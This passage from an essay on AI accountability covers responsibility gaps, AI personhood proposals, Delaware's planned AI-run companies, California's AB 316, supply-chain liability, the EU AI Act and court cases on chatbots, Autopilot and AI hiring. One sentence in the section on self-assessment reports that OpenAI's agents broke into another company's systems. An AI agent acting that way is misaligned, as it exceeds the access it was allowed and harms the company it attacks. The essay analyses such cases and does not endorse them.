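| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers care only about how well the model predicts default |

Matthias was concerned with a gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large companies and bureaucracies had made it hard to find anyone to blame even before learning machines. Automated driving adds to the difficulty because a crash can involve many parties, each of whom may have a legitimate excuse: a driver, a car maker, two software companies, the drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and issue licences.

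The gap in public accountability has a different cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how governments came to decide student loans, speeding fines and tax returns almost entirely by computer. This moved discretion from officials who met the public to managers and computer experts who turn the law into code. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, these experts often work for private companies, which makes their work harder for the public to examine.

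A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. If the law made the bank compensate all 200 applicants, the loan officer would still be unable to explain a score. If the vendor switched to a model the officer could understand, its engineers might still overlook self-employed people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call reliance on a single technical or legal fix "solutionism". They would address all four gaps by designing systems for meaningful human control, but they only sketch how.

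They also criticise people who dismiss the gap as a false problem, for underestimating how much difference AI makes. This seems a fair warning to anyone who finds Tigard's view reassuring. He is right that the applicant can demand reasons even if nobody deserves blame, but she will get them only if someone has kept the records, understands the model and has to reply.

### Whether some gaps are welcome

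John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but questions whether they are always bad. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers choices in which every option wrongs someone, as when a doctor has two dying patients and one bed. Whatever the doctor decides, she may feel guilty for years. If a machine chose, no person would have to bear that guilt, and Danaher thinks this can sometimes be a good reason to delegate the choice.

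Most loan refusals are not tragic in this sense. The bank can usually improve its decisions by collecting better data, and a responsibility gap would only make it less likely to try. Danaher's argument better fits a hardship fund with 50 grants and 80 equally deserving families. A random draw by computer would spare an official from choosing among them. But someone still decided to fund only 50 grants, and the 30 families who get nothing can reasonably ask that person why.

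Responsibility gaps can also harm people who had no part in the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can avoid blame have less reason to be careful, that victims may be less likely to receive compensation, and that a public with no legitimate target for its anger may come to feel helpless. Citing an earlier paper by Danaher, they add that people may look for a scapegoat.

### Making the AI system itself answerable

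If no human can fairly answer for a harm, perhaps the AI system could. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that personhood is a status that communities grant because it is useful. It consists of rights and responsibilities, and a community can assign some without the others. For example, a community could allow people to sue an AI agent without giving the agent a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

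Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. Maritime law faced a similar problem with ships, whose owners may live abroad or conceal their ownership through layers of companies. A court can therefore arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. For this, the agent would need a stable identity, such as an entry in a register.

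The proposal requires only that the agent own something worth seizing, so the usual objection to punishing machines, that they cannot suffer, barely applies. The proposal therefore offers a way to compensate victims but does not identify anyone who deserves blame.

The more serious objection is that personhood would protect the people who built the system. Suppose the vendor moves its scoring model into a separate legal entity that holds €300,000 and is solely liable for wrongful refusals. If every applicant claimed, the money would be gone in three months, and the vendor could keep any fees it had already taken out. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a precedent in Roman law. An enslaved person had no legal personhood but could run a business with a fund from his master. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but liable for other business only up to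 the value of the fund. He could limit his losses on that other business by deciding how much to put in.

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, is considering a trial of something similar. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. The company could own property, sue and be sued. Its single owner would have to give it adequate capital, and would be liable for its debts only if the owner failed to do so or used the company for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. Officials could suspend a company, and the programme, which excludes banking, would end after 30 months.

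Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say that such a company would give victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Both have an interest in the plan, since Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and would chair the committee that runs the trial, and Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework. Spotlight Delaware reports that the shield against liability is the incentive for companies to take part.

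The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would not shield participants from civil damages for their own acts and omissions, and criminal and consumer protection law would still apply to them. But Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that the bill would also exempt many of the records that companies give to regulators from the state's freedom of information law. This would make it harder for the public to learn why an AI-run company had harmed someone. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature. In October, James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

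Personhood may make sense for an agent that really has no owner. If it has an owner, victims can already sue that owner, and adding a second defendant with less money is more likely to hurt them than help. Mukherjee and Chang instead propose using the AI system as evidence about the people behind it. A court would examine the system's goals, predictions and safeguards, and draw conclusions about those people's intentions, foresight and care. For example, the scoring model might have detected that the nurses' payments looked unlike anything in its training data. If the vendor had given the bank no way to see that warning, a court could count this as a lack of care.

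### How lawmakers answer

Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI systems personhood. In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing them may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46.

The ban probably changes little in practice. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found that the defence it rules out "does not appear to have been used in California" and would probably fail. Supporters of the bill pointed to a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had promised a customer a discount that did not exist. The airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything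 on its website.

TechNet, a technology industry group, warned that the bill could amount to strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection disagreed, because the bill did not change the grounds for liability. The final text supports the committee, since under the California Civil Code a defendant can still present any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can argue that somebody else was at fault.

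For the same reason, AB 316 leaves the philosophical question largely open. If the nurses sued in California, the vendor could not argue that the model had acted by itself, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the error. The legislature seems to have changed its position on foreseeability. The committee's analysis of May 2025 quoted colleagues who thought the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. Amendments in September clarified which defences remained, and the final law expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. Courts do not appear to have applied it yet.

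Courts can often decide a case without settling what an AI system is. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed a defamation suit against Google to proceed. The suit concerns false statements that Google's chatbot Bard allegedly made about the activist Robby Starbuck. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge thought the case might raise new questions about AI, but that she decided this first stage on ordinary defamation precedents.

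European countries also disagree about foresight. Germany plans mostly to allow the defence that nobody could have discovered a product's defect, while Finland plans to deny it. This defence rests on much the same idea as Matthias's first step.

Australia is considering criminal penalties. Taylor (2026), in *Humans or robots?*, reports that the government plans mandatory safety standards for companies that build the most advanced AI. The lawyer Avinash Singh told him that no current offence covers harm that AI causes without human intent or negligence, and that the reforms would cover it with a "failure to prevent" offence. Britain has a similar offence for bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. If Australia allows such a defence, only companies that were careless about prevention will be punished, and no one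 will be guilty of the harm that careful companies cause. Without the defence, Australia will also convict companies that did nothing wrong, which is much harder to justify than making them pay compensation.

### Whether accountability needs blame

According to Matthias, calling someone responsible can mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she deserves a reaction such as resentment, censure or praise. His argument mainly threatens the second kind of responsibility. The bank's managers can explain why they launched the scoring system, what they knew about it and how they monitored it, even if nobody could have predicted the nurses' refusals.

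People who think accountability requires only an explanation and a remedy can accept everything Matthias says about blame. Bovens's definition of accountability does not mention fault, and strict liability makes companies pay for harm even when they are not at fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Floridi has argued that when many harmless actions add up to a harm, people should start from the harm to the victim, regardless of anyone's intentions. They should then ask who helped cause it and change their behaviour so that it does not happen again.

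Others think a scheme that compensated every victim without investigating fault would lack something important, because it would treat a careless vendor much like an unlucky one. A nurse who receives her €500 may also want someone to admit wrongdoing, if there was any. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that fair blame reinforces people's commitment to shared rules.

Both sides can still agree that a forum cannot know whether anyone deserves blame until someone has explained what happened. The claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem is about what the bank and the vendor knew and could have checked, and they hold most of the evidence. Suppose a regulator asks for the bank's records from June. If they show that a weekly check caught the problem after 70 refusals, the regulator can have the bank reconsider those applications without blaming anyone. If they show that an analyst reported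 the jump in the first week and her manager told her to leave it, there was no gap in responsibility, because the manager knew about the problem.

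## How responsibility is divided between developer, operator and user

The bank may not be able to tell from its own records why its system refused the nurses. Most AI systems come from a chain of suppliers, and the company that made a mistake may not be the one that could have noticed it or the one that can correct it.

### What each company in the chain can see

A developer trains a general-purpose model. Other companies, often called integrators, adapt it to a particular task or build it into a product. An operator such as the bank deploys the product, its employees use it, and the result affects the applicant. Chip makers, cloud companies and firms that label training data supply the companies involved.

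*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 9,700 organisations and their business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The map was built outward from 36 large model developers and could not include private deals, so it is most complete around the largest companies and probably misses many small vendors like the one in the loan example.

Suppose the vendor uses another company's language model to sort the payments in applicants' bank statements, and the model has labelled the nurses' wages as short-term loans. The model's developer does not know that anyone uses it for credit decisions. The vendor knows how much a short-term loan lowers the score, but has never heard of the hospitals' new payment company. The bank can see that it is refusing a lot of nurses, but not how the system reads their statements. The loan officer has a nurse's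 payslip, but less than a minute to look at it.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but little beyond that. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why an operator may not hear of a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know it has created one. The risk may also arise only when components from several companies work together, as in the nurses' case.

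The language model's developer also has more power than the vendor, because the developer may have thousands of customers while the vendor cannot run its product without the model. Cobbe and colleagues describe how large providers use this position to impose standard contracts that let them change or withdraw a service at will and that disclaim liability for what happens when people use it. A company that runs its model on its own servers also keeps control over the model, whereas a software company in 1996 lost most of its control over a program once it had sold the disk.

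Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows enough about both how a system was built and how it is used to assess its risks reliably. If they are right, this is a serious problem for the view that accountability consists of managing risk. The problem seems less serious for a credit score than for a language model that people use for thousands of purposes, because a credit score has one main use, and the vendor and the bank can talk to each other.

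AI agents make the chain harder to follow. A user gives the agent a goal, and the agent may choose tools and other agents to help reach it. The chain can differ from one task to the next, and the user may never learn which companies took part.

### Five rules for dividing responsibility

Suppose the vendor supplies ten banks of the same size, and each wrongly refuses 200 people a month. There are at least five ways to decide who should answer for these refusals.

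**Causal contribution.** Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly refused loans to 200 applicants. Data on irregular incomes would have prevented 100 of these refusals. A lower cut-off would have prevented 120, but would also have led to more bad loans. A loan officer with half an hour for each file would have caught 60. These numbers add up to 280, more than the total number of refusals, because some refusals could have been prevented in more than one way. Causation therefore shows who is partly responsible, but not how to divide the responsibility.

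The bank has the most control over its lending decisions because it chose the system, sets the cut-off and decides how long the officer can spend on a file, but only the vendor can change the model.

Responsibility should depend partly on what each party knew. Suppose a vendor knows that it trained a model mostly on salaried people, and the bank using the model knows that many of its applicants are self-employed. Each has half of the information needed to predict that the model may work poorly for those applicants. If only actual knowledge counted, companies would benefit from not looking, so what they could easily have found out has to count too.

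The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. If the ten banks each bought the income data for €30,000 a month, they would pay €300,000 in total. If the vendor could license it for all of them for €60,000, the vendor should do so. This rule applies even if nobody was careless. But who should act depends on what went wrong, since only the bank can give its officers more time.

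Responsibility could be divided in proportion to profit. If the system makes the bank €150,000 a month better off and earns the vendor €50,000, the bank would bear €75,000 of the €100,000 of harm and the vendor €25,000. The officer, who earns the same salary either way, would bear nothing.

| Rule | Who mainly answers in the loan case | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal contribution | Vendor, bank and officer | The contributions overlap |
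| Control | Bank for the decisions, vendor for the model | Formal control can be empty, as with a rushed officer |
| Knowledge | Vendor for the training data, bank for its applicants | It can reward ignorance |
| Cheapest prevention | Vendor for the income data | A court has to know what each safeguard costs |
| Profit | Bank | An operator that makes no profit would owe nothing |

The last two rules conflict most sharply, because the vendor can fix the data most cheaply while the bank gains most from the system. The conflict matters less if the companies can bargain. If each bank had to pay for its wrongful refusals, the income data would save it €50,000 a month, and its share of the vendor's licence would cost only €6,000. The banks would ask the vendor to buy the data. But they would have to know that the data could help, and the vendor would have to be willing to negotiate.

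A person harmed by an AI system should not have to work out each company's share of the responsibility. Under joint liability, which the EU's Product Liability Directive applies to the harms it covers, she can claim the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. If each company owes only its own share, she has to pursue all of them and bears the loss if one is bankrupt.

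Reed and colleagues would combine several of the rules. They propose dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping a regulated operator, such as the bank, primarily responsible. A regulator would then have one company to start with and a reason to question the others. Reed and colleagues do not explain what to do when the four criteria conflict. Microsoft, which supplies AI to many operators, funded the research, though the proposal would increase suppliers' duties.

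### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

The OECD's due diligence guidance avoids percentages. It distinguishes three degrees of involvement in a harm and attaches different duties to each.

A company that causes a harm should stop it and put it right. A company contributes to a harm if it plays a substantial part in it, either because its activities cause the harm in combination with those of others or because they lead or help another company to cause it. It should end its contribution, remedy its part of the harm, and use its influence over business partners to reduce what remains. A company that is only directly linked to a harm, through a business partner, should use its influence but owes no remedy.

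In one of the OECD's scenarios, Company X sells Company A a system that monitors workers through cameras, emails and internal messages. It can flag tiredness, aggression or frequent negative remarks about the employer. Company A had reportedly paid fines for union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. It uses the system in a warehouse and dismisses people it believes are organising a union. Company A causes the harm, and Company X contributes to it because the system's intended use was likely to do harm, the design lacked sufficient safeguards, and Company A's record made abuse more likely.

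In a variation, Company X provides the same system to an academic institution for a productivity study, and the institution secretly uses it on its own staff. The OECD decides that Company X did not substantially facilitate this harm, because the stated use was unlikely to hurt anyone and the customer did not look risky. This may be too generous to Company X, since the product has the same weak safeguards in both cases and it seems foreseeable that an employer of any kind would use it to watch its employees.

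The degree of involvement can also change over time. In another scenario, a company developing a system to detect skin cancer buys images from a supplier whose workers suffer mental harm from labelling graphic pictures without support. The company is directly linked to this harm, and if it keeps buying and does nothing about the harm, it may begin to contribute to it.

Under this test, the bank in the loan case would probably count as causing the wrongful refusals, and the vendor as contributing to them by selling a model with a known weakness. The language model's developer might be only directly linked to the nurses' refusals, but it could count as contributing if it learned of the problem and did nothing for six months. Each company can use its result to decide what to do next, which would be harder with a finding that the vendor is 40 per cent responsible. However, the test is voluntary,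 and companies apply it to themselves.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties by role. When a bank uses a vendor's credit-scoring system, the vendor, as provider, is responsible for how the system is built, and the bank, as deployer, for how it is used. The table shows their duties, which apply from December 2027.

| Subject | Vendor (provider) | Bank (deployer) |
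| --- | --- | --- |
| Before use | Assess whether the system conforms to the Act | Assess its effects on fundamental rights |
| Data | Use suitable and representative training data | Make sure the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Instructions | Write them | Follow them |
| Oversight | Make it possible | Assign competent people with authority |
| Problems | Correct the system | Tell the vendor and suspend use if the risk is serious |

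The loan officer is not in the table because the Act places these duties on the organisation he works for. Someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes does not count as a deployer either.

A bank can become a provider without building a system from scratch. Under Article 25, this happens in three situations:

- The bank puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
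- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which could include retraining the model on its own customers.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using a general chatbot to decide who gets a loan.

Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft of this rule because it could make a company several steps away from the original developer responsible for training and testing in which it had no part. That company could not really comply, so it would have a reason to pretend that it had, while the developer, which could comply, would have no obligations.

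The final Act addresses part of this objection. The original provider must co-operate with the new one, supply the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot's developer can therefore ban credit decisions in its terms and owe no help to a bank that ignores the ban. This is fair if the developer enforces its terms, but the ban mainly protects the developer if it knows that many banks ignore the terms and keeps collecting their fees.

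### Tasks for whoever can do them

In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, assign responsibility according to ability instead of role. They would make an organisation responsible for a risk management task if it has the information and capability to do something useful about it, or substantially more of them than others in the chain. The rule also covers an organisation that has the opportunity to develop the capability, so a company cannot avoid responsibility for a task by not hiring anyone who could do it.

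Under this rule, developers of general-purpose models test for dangerous capabilities, identify foreseeable misuse, and pass on what they know about their models' limits and past incidents. Companies further down the chain assess the risks of their particular use, ask for missing information, and report serious faults to the developer. A company that trains the model further should also take on some of the developer's testing, because the extra training can add new abilities.

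In the nurses' case, the bank would have had to report the jump in refusals, the vendor to trace it to the mislabelled wages, and the language model's developer to warn its other customers. The rule deals with the accountability horizon better than a fixed list of duties because it requires companies to pass information in both directions. But two companies may each believe the other is better placed to act, and because the profile is voluntary, nobody decides between them.

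### What experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on who is responsible for addressing 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to dangerous capabilities. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their ratings. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

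Experts rated responsibility for 24 risks on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received 4 to 5 for most. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 to 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert argued that making affected people responsible would misplace accountability, because they have little power to reduce the risks.

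The study shows that people who work on AI risk largely reject the idea that users should look after themselves. The anonymous rounds make it less likely that a few prominent experts swayed the rest. The study does not show that developers could prevent most of the harm, since nobody measured how well any safeguard works. The experts could nominate themselves, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Each rated only risks in their own field, so as few as 34 people assessed some risks.

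The ratings also combine three of the questions that the rules above keep apart, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as obligation, capability and causal influence together. An expert who gave developers a 5 may have meant that they cause the problem, that they can fix it, or that they ought to. The researchers acknowledge this and describe disagreement about responsibility as "largely normative". For example, two experts who agree on every fact about a cloud company may still disagree about whether it should answer for what its customers do.

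The study contains little about the loan case. Its median for developers of general-purpose models would apply to the company that developed the language model, while the vendor is closer to the study's category of specialised developer.

### How courts have divided fault

Courts have to decide how responsibility is divided in real disputes, and companies often argue that someone else should have checked. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its customer should have done so.

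After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could book a flight at once and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Air Canada blamed the chatbot itself and also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, replied that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts.

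*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defences that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, unlike a list of links to what other people have written. Schneier writes that the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it holds. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries a second, but this assumes that every search produces a summary.

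*Benavides v. Tesla* divided the fault for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he looked down for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed a distracted driver and said the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot, according to Fortune (2025). McGee settled a separate lawsuit.

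In August 2025 a jury found the driver, McGee, 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee's inattention reduced Tesla's share of the compensation but did not excuse the company. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when a business coalition asked the appeals court to throw out the award. The coalition argued that the verdict would oblige car makers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla,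 Inc* (2026).

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of the case go ahead. She reasoned that if the software recommends some candidates and rejects others, as Mobley alleged, employers have delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which can then be liable as their agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Under similar reasoning, a credit-scoring vendor could not avoid a discrimination claim just because the bank issues the refusals, though lending falls under different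 laws.

### When users have to check

Courts have held lawyers responsible for citing cases that AI invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the invented decisions after the court questioned them. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a solicitor who had cited 18 nonexistent cases after relying on research his client had done with AI. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on his client for legal research, and warned that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

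The lawyers and Moffatt all relied on incorrect answers from chatbots. But a lawyer has promised the court to check, is paid to do so, and can look up a case in a legal database within minutes. Moffatt had made no such promise, and he could check Air Canada's statement only against another of the airline's statements.

Drivers fall in between. They have a legal duty to watch the road and are able to see it, so it is reasonable to blame them when they don't watch. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla not to blame. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the Benavides case was the first in which the victim was a third party. Whatever the driver, McGee, should have done, Benavides Leon and Angulo had no chance to check anything. A manufacturer can also expect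 some drivers to stop paying attention when the car steers itself, and may have to design for that.

The argument that the user should have checked is strongest when the user had agreed to check and had the time and an independent source of information to do it. It is weak against customers who believe what a company tells them, and it should not defeat the claim of someone who never used the system. These conclusions rest on a handful of cases from different countries and areas of law, and the outcomes of two could still change on appeal or at trial.

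Like the lawyers, the loan officer is responsible for checking. But automation bias and a limit of 58 seconds per file make it unlikely that he will find much, and he has no second source for the score. It would be fair to blame him for ignoring a payslip that obviously contradicted the system's record, but not for missing a fault in the training data. The applicant is in Moffatt's position. She may notice that the bank has the wrong figure for her debt, but if she doesn't, the bank is still responsible for its own records.

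### Whether duties should move up the chain

The argument for giving more duties to developers is that they can correct a fault once for everybody. If the vendor adds the income data to its model, it prevents 1,000 wrongful refusals a month at ten banks, including banks that don't know about the problem. Many operators are also too small to test a model properly. Saeri and colleagues add that for some of the most serious risks, such as weapons, a user or operator would act too late or on too small a scale. One of the experts they surveyed compared AI developers to social media platforms, which can do more about false information than any individual who shares it.

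Central control also spreads the vendor's mistakes to every bank. If an update by the vendor raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 2 to 3 per cent, the ten banks would wrongly refuse 1,000 more people each month. This is a reason to make the vendor test its updates carefully and for each bank to keep testing them on its own applicants.

The case for leaving duties with operators is that harm depends on context. Suppose one of the ten banks lends mainly to farmers, who earn most of their income after the harvest. A model that works well for the other nine banks may classify these farmers as unemployed for the rest of the year. The bank's staff would recognise the mistake at once, while the vendor might not find it in data from all ten banks. The bank also has less reason to look for such mistakes if it expects the vendor to answer for everything.

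Upstream duties could also discourage useful products and open models, as strict liability might, and some developers could not fulfil them. A developer cannot withdraw a model it has published for anyone to download, as Barrett and colleagues note, so a duty to repair the model later would have little effect. The developer can still test the model before releasing it.

Each argument is right about a different kind of fault. Developers should answer for defects that appear wherever people use the model, and operators for those that depend on local circumstances. The difficult cases, like that of the nurses, arise from a combination of the two. For these, the most useful duty is probably to pass on information quickly, because neither company can fix a problem it cannot see. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI providers could be required to ask customers what they intend to do with a service,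 much as banks have to identify their customers. The developer of the language model would then at least know that someone was using it to assess loans. But the developer would have to rely on the vendor's answer, and would see little of what happened beyond the vendor.

### What evidence would settle the division

Much of the dispute is about who can find and fix faults, and researchers could test that. They could take copies of a scoring system and plant 20 faults in them, such as missing data on the self-employed, mislabelled wages or a wrong cut-off. Vendors, banks and loan officers would each look for the faults with the information they normally have, and the researchers would record what each group found, how long it took and what a repair would cost. If vendors found 16 of the faults and banks found four, it would make little sense to give banks most of the testing. In a second round,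 the groups could share their information. If they then found almost all the faults, requiring them to share it would help more than dividing the tasks differently.

Investigators could reconstruct real failures, as they do after plane crashes, and ask at each step who knew about the problem and who could have stopped it. A hundred such reports would be better evidence than lawsuits, which are rare and often end in a settlement. Regulators could compare operators before and after the AI Act's duties take effect to see whether vendors disclose more and whether wrongful refusals fall.

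None of this would decide who should pay. Suppose the planted faults showed that the vendor could prevent most wrongful refusals for a tenth of what it would cost the banks. Someone who wants to reduce harm as cheaply as possible would make the vendor pay, while someone who thinks that whoever profits from a risk should bear it would still make the banks pay most of the cost.

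## Whether companies' own risk controls hold them to account

However lawmakers divide duties between developer, vendor and bank, someone has to check that each company does its part. Often the company checks itself. Suppose the vendor decides that its scoring system may wrongly refuse up to 3 per cent of applicants, tests the system on data it chose, measures a rate of 2 per cent and approves the release. In Bovens's terms, the vendor is then both the actor, which has to explain its conduct, and the forum, which judges the explanation and decides the consequences if it is poor.

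The companies that build the most capable AI models also set the capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, run most of the tests, and judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

### The case for and against self-assessment

Defenders of self-assessment argue that only insiders have the expertise and access to do it well. The vendor's engineers know which data they left out and which tests gave odd results, while an outsider who visits for two weeks may not know what to ask for. President Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, saying that it is "very hard" for somebody to "get into these models" because they are so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

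Once a company has published a commitment, outsiders can also check whether the company keeps it, at least where the evidence is public. Researchers scored the 16 companies that signed voluntary AI commitments to the White House in 2023 on 30 indicators, using public information up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. But a good score for disclosure does not mean that a company's controls work. A year and a half later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

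Critics fear that paperwork will replace scrutiny. The accounting scholar Michael Power warned in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's control systems instead of its work. Such an auditor would confirm that the vendor reviews its error rate every month and that a manager signs the minutes. She might never look at a refused application or ask whether the error rate is right. The bank could then tell its customers that auditors had approved the system.

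### What an audit needs

In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, described what a thorough internal audit of an AI system would involve. They borrowed methods from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Auditors would work alongside the engineers before launch, and each stage would produce documents for the final report.

For the credit-scoring system, they would begin by asking what it is for and whom it could harm. They would find out who built each part, so they know whom to question, and collect the documents that the engineers should have written, such as a description of the training data. Then they would run their own tests, perhaps by submitting applications from people with seasonal incomes. Finally, they would compare the results with the company's principles, rate the risks and propose a plan to reduce them.

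An audit like this could catch the problem with self-employed applicants before it cost anyone €500. But the auditors apply the company's own principles, and the company pays their salaries. If the head of sales wants to launch anyway, the auditors can only object, unless the board has given them the power to stop a release. Raji and colleagues present internal audits as a complement to external ones.

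An external auditor is more independent, but the company controls the auditor's access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems they could find if they also saw its inner workings, its training data and the developer's own test results. In the loan case, an auditor limited to queries could discover that changing the district alters the score, but would not learn that the vendor's engineers had seen the same effect in April and released the model anyway.

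Even with full access, the auditor could count wrongful refusals only if the bank made test loans to people it had refused. If it lent to 100 of the 2,000 people it refuses each month, chosen at random, about ten would repay, but the number could easily be four or 16 by chance. Her estimate of monthly wrongful refusals could therefore be anywhere from 80 to 320. With 1,000 test loans, the range would narrow to about 160 to 240, but around 900 borrowers would default, and the bank might reasonably refuse to accept those losses for a more precise estimate.

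Audits also work better when auditors are independent of the companies they audit. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat and published in 2013. Normally, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. These auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

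The experiment shows that changing who picks and pays the auditor can reduce harm. But AI auditors often have no agreed limit to apply, whereas an inspector can measure smoke with an instrument and compare it with a legal limit. Somebody therefore has to set a standard for the AI auditor. If the vendor sets it at 3 per cent, even an honest auditor will approve a system that wrongly refuses 200 people a month.

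Finally, a bad result must have consequences for the company, and publicity is sometimes enough. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that software from three companies often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions, and when Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests, the error rate for these women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group. The comparison suggests that the audit caused the improvement, although the companies may have improved mainly on the kind of photographs that the auditors used. The tests also did not measure how many people the changes spared from harm.

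### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to have an independent auditor audit the tools every year for bias by race and sex. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

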